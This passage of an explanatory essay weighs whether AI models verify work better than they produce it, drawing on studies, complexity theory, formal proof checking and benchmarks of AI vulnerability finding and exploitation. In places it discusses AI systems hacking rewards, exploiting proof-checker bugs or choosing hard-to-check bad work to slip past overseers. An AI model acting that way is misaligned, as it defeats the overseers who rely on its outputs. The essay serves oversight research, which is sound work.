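Multiplying the rates assumes that the two verdicts are independent. They may not be, because a model that is unsure about a game could tend to accept both scores or reject both. Whether or not the verdicts are independent, the chance that the model accepts only Alice's score must be between 68% and 80%.

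Consulting a second model helps less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false basketball score 2.3 times as often as expected under independence, and the same false share-index value 3.3 times as often.

Davidson and colleagues also report that distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, widens the gap. The table gives their averages across the three datasets. An added column adjusts for guessing as before, by subtracting 50 points and doubling the result.

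| Model | Right answers produced | Correct judgments | Correct judgments, allowing for guessing | Hit rate on false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 46% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 63% | 26% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 39% | Below zero | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 66% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 64% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 34% | 56% |

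The raw gap grows from 28 points to 39 in the GPT models and from 18 to 31 in the Gemini models. After the correction, there is almost no gap in the larger models, and distillation does not create one. The raw gap grows mainly because production scores can fall to zero, while a model that only guesses when judging still scores about 50%. Nano's production score of zero is also partly due to it often declining to give an answer, though it never declined to judge one.

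This is consistent with the basketball result, because the averages combine facts the models can both state and recognize with facts they know almost nothing about, and only the facts in between show a gap. The last column may matter most for oversight, because the smaller Gemini models caught far fewer false answers than the largest one did, and small, cheap models are natural candidates for overseers.

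Letting the models reason for longer did not help them recall facts, and it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept answers, whether true or false. With more reasoning, GPT 5.4 Mini accepted 91% of true answers, up from 71%, but rejected 43% of false ones, down from 54%.

### The same models as listeners and speakers

In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Judith Sieker and Sina Zarrieß tested 14 models on three tasks involving the use of language in context. Each model had to respond appropriately as a speaker and judge a response to the same item as a listener.

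The clearest results come from a task about choosing between words such as "a" and "the". For example, a speaker should say "the sun" and not "a sun" because there is only one sun in our sky. The models acted as speakers by filling a gap in a German sentence with one of two words, and as listeners by judging whether a completed sentence was appropriate. Guessing would be right about half the time in either role, so it doesn't favour the listener.

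Ten of the 14 models did better as listeners. Qwen-3-14B judged 98% of the sentences correctly but chose the right word in only 42%. For OpenAI's GPT-4o the figures were 92% and 67%. GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word but judged only 86% and 82% of the sentences correctly.

Hu and colleagues' explanation for their own results does not fit this gap well, because the speaker had only two words to choose from. A more likely cause is that most of the models tended to choose "a", perhaps because the story before it also used "a". When "the" was the right word, many models did no better than chance as speakers, yet judged nearly all the sentences correctly, so they could detect an error that they tended to make themselves. When "a" was right, many were almost perfect as speakers, and the listener's advantage largely disappeared.

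The second task used questions that contain a false assumption, such as one about the current king of France. The speaker had to challenge the assumption, and the listener had to label whether an answer accepted it, rejected it or was unclear. The task covered only three models. On one of the two datasets, Mistral-7B challenged 2% of the assumptions and labelled 33% of the answers correctly, which is the score expected from choosing among three labels at random. Correcting for chance reduces LLaMA-8B's score as a listener from 44% to about 16%, the same as its score as a speaker. On the other dataset, GPT-4o still did slightly better as a listener after this correction, scoring about 44% against 38% as a speaker.

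Even this may overstate the listeners' ability, because the prompt told them what the false assumption was. They only had to recognize whether an answer challenged it, while the speaker had to find the assumption before challenging it.

In the third task, the speaker completed a logical conclusion with a colour and the listener judged whether a conclusion followed. Most models scored close to 50% as listeners, so an apparent gap like LLaMA-8B's (51% as a listener, 3% as a speaker) reflects guessing. GPT-4.1 did better as a speaker (69%) than as a listener (41%), and GPT-5 was perfect in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5% as a listener, mostly because its answers were in the wrong format.

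Sieker and Zarrieß also asked whether a model that judged an item correctly was more likely to respond correctly to the same item. Sometimes it was. GPT-4.1 completed the logical conclusion correctly for 97% of the items it had judged correctly and 50% of those it had misjudged. But on the "a" and "the" task, the relationship was usually absent or negative. GPT-4o chose the right word for 64% of the items it had judged correctly and for all of the few it had misjudged. The habit of saying "a" could explain this too, since it makes the right word easy to produce on some items that are harder to judge.

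A model's ability to produce answers and its ability to recognize them are therefore poor guides to each other. A developer who wants to use a model as a verifier has to test how well it judges the kind of material it will be given. Even training a model to judge may not be enough. M-Prometheus-14B, which its developers had trained to evaluate other models' outputs, judged 80% of the sentences in the "a" and "the" task correctly, fewer than most of the general-purpose models did.

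### Earlier evidence that production comes first

In 2023, two studies seemed to show that language models could produce good answers without understanding them. Both used models that are now several generations old, but the measurement problems they raise still apply.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. In one version of each task, the model wrote a response and human raters judged whether it was acceptable. In the other, it had to select the right response from a list. On ten of the datasets, at least one of the models did better than people at writing but worse at selecting.

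The paradox holds if a model understands less than a person who produces equally good work would. It doesn't require the model to be worse at understanding than at producing. In the study's image tests, the systems were more accurate at selecting pictures than at generating them. Those tests used different systems for selecting and generating, so they could not show whether a single system is better at one than the other.

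The researchers then made the wrong options harder to rule out. GPT-4 always selected the right summary of an article when the wrong ones were on unrelated topics, but its accuracy fell to 19% when they were wrong in subtle ways. People remained consistently accurate. In another test, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design. The researchers assumed, but did not test, that people would answer such questions about their own writing almost perfectly.

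Hu and Frank suggest that the difficult wrong options may explain why production came out ahead. The scoring probably contributed too, because a model could write any acceptable summary but had to select the one that counted as right. Davidson and colleagues see no contradiction with their own results, because West and colleagues studied different kinds of task, but they consider it an open question why the results went in opposite directions. The fall to 19% is still a warning for oversight, because a successful reward hack also resembles good work.

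A later reversal has a similar weakness. *GuessBench* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash successfully drew a named object as a construction in the video game Minecraft 80% of the time, but identified what other constructions showed only 40% of the time. Many different drawings could pass, since a drawing only had to contain the right things and look plausible, while a guess had to match the intended answer.

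In the other study from 2023, *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues measured how often a model's judgments agree with its own answers. They had observed that ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. A model that approved every answer would always agree with itself, so on some tasks they asked the model for both a right and a wrong answer, then had it judge one of them. On other tasks, the model chose between two answers in a random order. In both cases, a model that guessed when judging would be consistent half the time.

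GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time on average. Its consistency was 95% on factual questions but 52%, barely better than guessing, on a task where it had to write to match an assigned persona and ignore a conflicting instruction.

A model that makes the same mistake twice is consistent but not accurate, and a contradiction between two responses does not show which one is wrong. Li and colleagues retrained a weaker model, Alpaca-30B, on the cases in which its answers and judgments agreed, which raised its consistency from 60% to 93%. Accuracy usually improved as well, but on one kind of arithmetic puzzle, the share that the model solved fell from 63% to 48% between the first and third rounds of retraining, while consistency rose from 82% to 97%.

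*RankAlign* (2025) later replaced the single yes-or-no comparison with a correlation between how strongly a model favours each of many candidate answers when producing and how strongly it favours them when judging. This can detect partial agreement that a yes-or-no test would miss. But it too measures whether the two abilities agree, so the correlation can be high even when the model is poor at both.

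Li and colleagues' accuracy figures for Alpaca-30B before retraining are more direct evidence of which ability was ahead. After correction for guessing, the model was worse at judging answers than at producing them on ordinary arithmetic (49% against 67%) and factual questions (31% against 66%), but far better at judging on the arithmetic puzzles (94% against 44%). One puzzle gives 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 and asks for a change to one number on the left that makes the total 52. Changing the 4 to a 1 works. Checking this takes two multiplications and an addition, but finding it means working backwards from 52 or trying one change after another.

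## When is checking easier than producing, as a matter of logic?

The arithmetic puzzle is easy to check because the proposed answer contains all the evidence a checker needs. There is a logical reason to expect checking to be easier than producing only where such evidence exists and somebody supplies it. A working exploit is evidence that a flaw exists, and anyone can test it by running it. Only a proof can show that a program has no flaws. Certifying that a system is safe is therefore much harder than confirming a reported flaw.

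### A round trip through ten cities

Suppose an airline serves ten cities but flies between only some pairs of them, always in both directions. A traveller wants a round trip that visits each city once and returns to the start. If a friend proposes a trip, the traveller can check it by looking up its ten flights. Without a proposal, a traveller searching blindly may have to try every possible trip. With the starting city fixed, the other nine can come in 9! = 362,880 orders. This counts each trip twice, once in each direction, so there are 9!/2 = 181,440 possible trips. With 20 cities, a check takes 20 look-ups, but there are about 61 quadrillion possible trips.

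Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as the square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer fast. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check fast. "Is there a round trip?" belongs to NP, because the trip is the evidence.

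Every question in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the evidence and work out the answer itself. In this sense checking is never harder than solving. But this argument works only if the checker can use any method the solver can, and a weaker overseer may not be able to.

Nobody has proved that NP contains any question that is not also in P. The problem has been open since 1971, and most researchers expect the two classes to differ (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is 96% confident that they do. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) explains that he lowered his confidence from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow such searches must be. He raised it again in November 2026, after both companies proved an algebraic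 analogue of P ≠ NP. The best-known mathematical reason for thinking that checking is easier than finding is therefore still a conjecture, and searching is faster than many researchers had assumed.

Even a proof that P ≠ NP would reveal little about a particular task. It would show that every fast method fails on some maps, but most maps could still be easy. If the airline flew between every pair of cities, for example, any order would work. P ≠ NP also concerns how the work grows as maps get larger. Small maps can still be quick to solve, since a computer can go through 181,440 trips in less than a second. The proof also wouldn't show what a particular model has learned, so a model could be bad at checking trips even though a fast method for checking them exists.

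### One flaw or none

It is sometimes easy to show that a map has no round trip. For example, a city with only one connection cannot be part of one. But nobody knows a form of evidence that works for every map without a round trip and is always quick to check. Questions whose "no" answers have such evidence belong to a class called co-NP, which most researchers expect to differ from NP.

Software has the same imbalance. A person can show that a program has a flaw by giving one input that triggers it, and a sceptic can check this by running the program. Showing that the program has no flaws requires ruling out every input. A program that reads only 20 bytes has 256²⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, and trying a billion of them every second would take more than 10³¹ years. In practice testers try a sample, so they can miss flaws. Similarly, one transcript can show that a model has hacked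 its reward, but honest transcripts, however many there are, can't rule out that it will do so later.

### The debate over verification

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do, tasks that are about as hard to check as to do, and tasks that are harder to check. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

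These difficulties are of different kinds. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* likens dividing tasks into "easy to verify" and "hard to verify" to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. Testing the diet, for instance, is expensive but logically possible.

Wei points out that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a maths problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests saves people from reading a program line by line. He also observes that a website like Instagram takes engineers years to build, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works. This is true of the features a visitor can see, but a visitor cannot tell by clicking around whether an attacker could steal users' passwords, because that would require checking that a flaw is absent.

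His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five helpful conditions:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The verdicts closely track the quality of the solutions.
- The checker can rank solutions by quality.

Wei predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. Demonstrating a software exploit meets most of his conditions, while certifying that a program has no flaws meets few of them. If he is right, training should improve models more readily at producing exploits than at ruling them out. It should also narrow the gap between checking and producing on tasks that are easy to check.

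Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is more optimistic about checking. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he argues that verifying is much easier than generating in almost every field of research and development. He therefore expects people to be able to evaluate AI systems' contributions to alignment research. He still agrees with Yudkowsky that there is a good chance of powerful AI systems deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity.

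In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the principle that checking is generally easier than producing. By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. P ≠ NP would therefore show only that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check, which he considers a much less impressive claim.

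His counterexample is the halting problem. It is easy to write a program that halts, or eventually stops, such as a one-line program that prints "hello". But no algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts.

### When any valid answer will do

Formal languages offer a more gradual version of Wentworth's example. A formal grammar is a set of rules for building strings of symbols. One simple grammar starts with "()" and has two rules: put brackets around any valid string, or join two valid strings. Anyone can produce a valid string, such as "(()())", by applying the rules a few times. To judge a string someone else supplied, a person has to work out whether any sequence of these steps could have produced it.

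Judging a string of brackets is easy, but *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (Peyrichou, 2026) describes how judging strings becomes harder as grammars become more powerful. For the simplest grammars, the work grows in proportion to the length of the string. For the next level, which includes the bracket grammar, a standard general method takes time proportional to the cube of the length, so a string twice as long takes eight times as long to judge. Higher levels can require exponential time, and at the top level no algorithm gives the right answer for every string. At every level below the top, producing some valid string takes only one step per rule applied.

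Peyrichou nevertheless rejects the slogan that generation is easy and recognition hard, because few people want just any valid string. A speaker has to express a particular meaning, and such constraints can make production as hard as recognition or harder. He cites work by Song and colleagues that treats turning a representation of meaning into a sentence as a version of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip. He considers the fundamental difference to be that the recognizer always has to deal with the string it gets, while the producer may be free to choose.

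The producer's freedom to choose what to produce explains why checking is easier than producing for the round trip but harder for the halting problem. The traveller and the friend have the same map. But someone asked for a program that halts can choose the simplest one, while the checker in Wentworth's example has to cope with any program. An AI system asked to do a particular job has less freedom, because the job constrains its output. If it were trying to get bad work past an overseer, though, it could choose the version that was hardest to check.

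### Whether the overseer can send work back

The longest exchange under Wentworth's post concerns whether an overseer must be able to handle every possible program. One critic replied that someone who asks for a program that halts and gets one whose behavior is unclear can ask for another. The critic compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It is hard to tell whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough, but the customer can ask for a taller one.

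An overseer can also require the producer to supply evidence. Another participant gave the example of semiprimes, numbers that are the product of two primes. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 is easy. Someone who sees only 8,633 has to find its factors to check that it is a semiprime, and this becomes impractical on ordinary computers when the primes are hundreds of digits long. If the producer also supplies the two primes, the check is easy. An overseer can therefore turn a hard question into an easy one by rejecting everything that comes without checkable evidence. However, this also rejects good work whose quality is hard to demonstrate, which raises the false-alarm rate.

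Wentworth answered that a producer may be trying to fool the checker. He argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem, and that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. The critic agreed about arbitrary software, but thought that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. The critic added that it is hard to tell whether a program has a security flaw, but usually easy to verify a correct claim that it has one. AI systems could look for the flaws and people could confirm them. Debate, a proposed oversight method in which AI systems criticize each other's claims, relies on a similar idea.

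In support, the critic mentioned the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code. In the entries the critic had looked at, laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly once somebody pointed it out. This is evidence that people can recognize a flaw they are shown, but not that they could find it themselves.

A third participant objected that fixing one reported flaw after another never lets people know that none remain. The critic's proposal doesn't solve this problem. A meaningful chance of being caught may deter a human fraudster, but it offers less protection if a single missed flaw could be catastrophic. An overseer with a 90% chance of catching each of ten independent flaws would catch all ten only about 35% of the time.

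The two sides also disagreed about what to infer from the lack of known flaws that are hard to recognize even after someone points them out. Wentworth thought this was weak evidence, because people would probably not notice such flaws if they existed. The critic replied that people could look for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to recognize, and could settle disputes about software by carrying out the attack. This reply is stronger for software exploits than for reward hacks, because running a program does not show what its user wanted.

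In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth's best guess was that he and Christiano differ about AI mainly because Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally easy. One reader objected that "verification is easier than generation" is a different claim from "verification is easy". In the discussion of the post, Wentworth argued that one hard-to-verify property is enough to prevent people from handing alignment over to AI, if their survival depends on that property.

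The reader's distinction is right, but it supports Wentworth's argument. If a piece of work took a thousand years to produce and a hundred to check, checking would be ten times easier but still too slow to be useful to an overseer. Oversight depends on whether people can check the properties they most need to know about in the time they have.

### Learning to check without learning to produce

P and NP concern the best possible methods, not what a model learns. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that a language model can learn to verify answers without learning to produce them. They study models that act as reward models, which score answers to guide the training or use of language models. In their setting, the score of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* depends on how much more probable training has made that answer:

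score(*x*, *y*) = β × ln[π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)]

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the trained model gives the answer, π₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a reference model (usually the same model before training) gives it, and β is a positive constant. The trained model counts as a verifier with margin δ if every correct answer scores at least δ higher than every incorrect one.

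According to the theorem, a model can be such a verifier even if its probability of producing a correct answer is at most *e*^(δ/β) times the reference model's. For example, suppose we multiply the reference model's probability of every correct answer by ten and then scale all the probabilities down so that they add up to one. Every correct answer now scores higher than every incorrect one by β × ln 10, so the new model ranks them perfectly. But if the reference model gave a correct answer one time in a billion, the new model does so at most ten times in a billion.

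A corollary extends this to problems of growing size. If the reference model's chance of success falls too quickly for repeated attempts to be practical, the verifier's chance of success can too. The theorem assumes that every answer is either correct or incorrect. It shows only that such a model can exist, not that training would find it, because the construction relies on knowing in advance which answers are correct.

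Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on the round-trip problem, using maps that each had at least one round trip. The training data paired an order of stops that formed a round trip with one that did not. On new maps, the model scored the correct order higher in 99.3% of pairs, where guessing would be right half the time. When asked to produce a round trip, it never succeeded, even on the maps it had trained on.

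Guessing cannot explain this gap, although the model only had to choose between two candidates. The researchers also found that reward models of this kind depend heavily on the exact wording of answers. These models usually did worse on paraphrased or translated answers than reward models with a separate scoring component. A model that learns to recognize good answers in one form may therefore fail to recognize them in another.

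### A proof 17 million lines long

Checking works best when the producer supplies complete evidence and a machine can check all of it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that the zeros of a function closely connected with the prime numbers all lie on a single line, apart from a known series of exceptions. Any other zero off that line would have refuted it, so proving it meant ruling out infinitely many possibilities.

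Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They confirmed four things:

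1. The formal statement of the hypothesis was correct.
2. The code compiled without errors.
3. The code proved that statement and not some other one.
4. The proof was valid.

The Riemann Hypothesis had been an open question for 167 years. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that, once the files were ready, one checking program accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer, and another in about 28 minutes.

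Proof checkers can have flaws. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in them that year. Some people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof it had been asked for, which would be both a software exploit and a reward hack. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to, but he still wrote a checker that has been formally proved never to accept a false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran it and several independently written checkers on an exported copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

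No checker can verify that a formal statement means what people intended. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which is only two lines long. Even a statement that short can be wrong. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean assigns it a value there anyway, so the statement has to exclude that point. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, 2025) describes how people noticed that the first formal statement of the hypothesis might have been trivially false.

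The Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a similar example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that the equation *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. A straightforward translation of this into Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the translation as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it.

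A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. The Xena post reports that OpenAI released Lean code with 290 theorems, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a computer had checked the code could easily have been misled.

Checking a statement can also take a lot of work. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous result, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

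A reliable verdict does not require understanding either. Rubinstein (2026) wrote *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a guide to the proof for human readers, with the help of AI. Two days after the proof's release, the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove. Mathematicians knew that the proof was correct before they could explain why it worked.

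An AI system could likewise supply a formal proof that a program never performs some forbidden action, and a weaker overseer could check the proof by machine. People would still have to decide which actions to forbid, and the proof would not cover any flaw they had left out. Reward hacks are harder to rule out this way because nobody has a general formal definition of doing what the user wanted.

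## Could AI systems find software flaws before they could exploit them?

Few programs come with a proof that they are safe, so defenders have to search them for flaws. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting the ones it found. But a month later, a newer Anthropic model routinely exploited the same flaws, and by December two OpenAI models could take over a simulated company network without help. In other tests from the same period, models were better at exploiting flaws than at finding them, largely because they were given different information. Most of these tests compare finding with exploiting, and few measure the ability an overseer would need most, which is judging a suspected flaw or a proposed fix supplied by someone else.

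### Twenty-two flaws and two exploits

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Opus 4.6 searched the code of the Firefox web browser for two weeks. It reported its first vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use, after 20 minutes. By the end it had scanned nearly 6,000 files, and the researchers had sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which develops Firefox. The reports included 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. That is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in Firefox in all of 2025.

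The researchers then gave the model the flaws it had found and asked it to exploit them. To succeed, it had to read and write a file on the target computer, as an attacker would. Over several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, it succeeded in two cases. Those exploits worked only in a test environment where the researchers had removed some of the browser's usual protections.

At first sight, this is a very strong case of comprehension preceding production. The model was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, even though finding a flaw is harder than recognizing one. Guessing is not a concern, because random yes-or-no answers would not produce a browser exploit.

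However, the two results are not measured on the same scale. The model could report any flaws it noticed during the search, and nobody knows how many it missed. For the exploitation task, it had to work with particular flaws, some of which may have been useless to an attacker. The search also required some production, because the model backed up its suspicions with inputs that made the browser crash. So the experiment partly compares crashing a program with the harder task of taking control of it, and both are kinds of production.

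Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that defenders had the advantage for the time being. But they thought the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them was unlikely to last very long, given the rate of progress.

### One month later

The gap between finding flaws and exploiting them lasted about a month. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published on April 7, reports that Anthropic repeated the Firefox experiment with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. It built working exploits 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. These figures count attempts, so many of the exploits may have used the same few flaws. They still suggest that Opus 4.6 usually failed because it lacked the skill rather than because the task was impossible.

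Another of Anthropic's tests measures finding and exploiting flaws on one scale. The models look for ways to crash about a thousand open-source projects, starting from some 7,000 places in the code, and Anthropic grades the worst crash from each on five tiers, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control of the program (tier 5). For Opus 4.6, the worst crash was at tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, at tier 2 in about 100 and at tier 3 in one, and it never reached tier 4 or 5. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, at least twice as many as Opus 4.6, and took complete control of ten programs.

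Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to exploit software flaws. Carlini and colleagues attribute its increased ability to do so to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and say the same improvements made it better at fixing flaws. A developer therefore can't ensure that a model learns to detect flaws before it learns to exploit them just by leaving exploits out of the training.

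The gap remained in some cases. Mythos Preview found a flaw in a program that cloud companies use to keep their customers' systems separate, but could not turn it into a working exploit. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues found a gap only for facts of intermediate familiarity. A stronger model may close the gap on one set of flaws and open it on a harder set that its predecessor could not find.

### When an exploit confirms a flaw

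Outside reviewers were more confident about the improvement in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well models build exploits. On that combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

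The best models had already nearly mastered every comparable benchmark for finding flaws, so Epoch AI looked instead at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 organizations had disclosed. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering partner organizations up to $100 million worth of model use to search their software, so the increase could reflect more searching rather than better searching. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

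The test on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, supports the more modest view. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on the code. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. This was a hard test, though, because the easy flaws were already gone, and it covered only one codebase.

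Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws lies mainly in judging how serious they are and in raising fewer false alarms. The maintainers of curl and the internet company Cloudflare both remarked on how few false alarms it raised. This seems to be partly because the model is good at building exploits. A model that suspects a flaw can try to exploit it, and if the exploit works, the flaw is real.

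Here production helps recognition, because a model that can build an exploit can use that skill to check its suspicions. This is the reverse of the order expected from children, who don't usually need to say "fish" to understand it.

A flaw can be confirmed without a full exploit. For flaws in how programs use memory, standard tools detect the crash automatically, and Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 Firefox reports described real bugs, though only some of the bugs had security implications. The model and the tool achieved this accuracy together, so it is little evidence of how well Opus 4.6 would have done if it had only read the code and given a verdict.

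Proof by exploit is also one-sided, because a successful exploit shows that a flaw is dangerous, but a failed attempt may only show that the attacker was not good enough. If Mozilla had required a working exploit from Opus 4.6 before accepting a report, it would have had very few false alarms, but it would have dismissed nearly all of the 22 vulnerabilities, including most of those it rated as high severity.

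### What each test gives the agent

Other tests give conflicting results on whether finding or exploiting flaws is harder. Two of them use smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. In February 2026, OpenAI and two partners released EVMbench, the first large test of AI agents (models that can use tools and act over many steps) on smart contracts. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) repeated the test with more agents and added 22 attacks that took place after the models' release. An earlier test, *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), uses 40 flaws that companies had paid people for reporting.

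| Test | Finding: what the agent got and had to do | Best score | Exploiting: what the agent got and had to do | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench | Got the code, wrote a report | 45.6% | Got contracts running on a private blockchain, had to take their funds | 72.2% |
| New attacks | Got the code, wrote a report | 65% | Got a copy of the real blockchain from just before the attack, had to make a profit | 0% |
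| BountyBench | Got the code and a running system, had to build a working exploit | 12.5% | Got the same and full details of the flaw, had to build a working exploit | 67.5% |

The agent that scores best at finding flaws does not always score best at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 took part in three of these comparisons within a few weeks, and it was better at finding in two and better at exploiting in the other. It found far more flaws in Firefox than it could exploit. When Peng and colleagues reran EVMbench, it found 47.5% of the flaws and scored 58.3% for exploiting. On the new attacks, it found 65% and exploited none.

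EVMbench's scores for finding and exploiting flaws cannot be compared directly because the two tasks cover different sets of flaws. In the finding task, an agent had to report as many of the 120 flaws in 40 projects as it could. The exploiting task used a selected subset, which contained 24 flaws in the rerun. The feedback also differed, since an agent attacking a running contract can see whether the money moves, but an agent writing a report cannot tell what it has missed.

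EVMbench concluded that finding flaws was the main obstacle, and there was some good evidence for this. With hints from people, one agent's score on the exploit task rose from 65.2% to 95.7%, so working out what was wrong must have been a large part of that task too. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fixed 90.2% of the flaws once it was told which mechanism was broken.

Peng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from the 22 new attacks. Five agents each tried to reproduce all of them, with up to six hours per attempt. None of the 110 attempts made a profit, although real attackers had succeeded every time. The agents mostly read code and looked up data without settling on a plan, or gave up after several failures.

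Exploiting may have dropped to zero on the new attacks because agents had seen the older flaws in their training data. About 36 of the 40 EVMbench projects date from before August 2025, and somebody may have published accounts of how to exploit them. But if memory fully explained the drop, finding flaws should also have become harder on the new attacks, and Opus 4.6 did better at it. The exploiting task had also become more demanding, since the agents had to collect information from a real blockchain and assemble everything the attack required. Because the attacks were newer and the task was harder, the drop doesn't show which change mattered more.

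The scores for finding flaws are hit rates without false-alarm rates. EVMbench checks whether an agent's report mentions the known flaws, but does not penalize it for reporting flaws that don't exist. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their own test has the same weakness and that these agents probably perform worse in practice than their scores indicate.

Finding flaws and exploiting them also seem to be fairly separate skills. Peng and colleagues tested 26 combinations of model and software. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came last at finding flaws, with 16.7%, but tied for fourth out of 15 at exploiting them, with 45.8%. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro came fourth at finding and tenth at exploiting. The researchers ran most combinations only once, so small differences mean little, but luck is a less likely explanation for the gap between Gemini 3 Pro's two rankings.

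These results predate Mythos Preview. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview exploited every flaw it was tested on in a different set of smart contracts, which attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Those attacks could have been in its training data, so this doesn't show how well it would have done on the 22 new ones.

BountyBench's finding task required the agent to discover a flaw and build a working exploit for it, while its exploiting task supplied the details of the flaw and required only the exploit. An agent that could not build exploits would have scored zero on both, however many flaws it noticed. The difference between 12.5% and 67.5% therefore measures the value of being told about the flaw, and cannot show that models exploit flaws more easily than they find them.

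A rough calculation can separate discovering flaws from exploiting them. The agent with the best finding score, which ran OpenAI's o3 model, scored 12.5% for finding and 47.5% for exploiting. If it could exploit the flaws it discovered as often as those it was told about, it discovered about 26% of the flaws (12.5 divided by 47.5). If it could exploit every flaw it discovered, it discovered only 12.5%. Either figure would make this agent worse at finding flaws than at exploiting them, but the flaws an agent discovers may be unusually easy or hard to exploit, and 12.5% is only five flaws out of 40.

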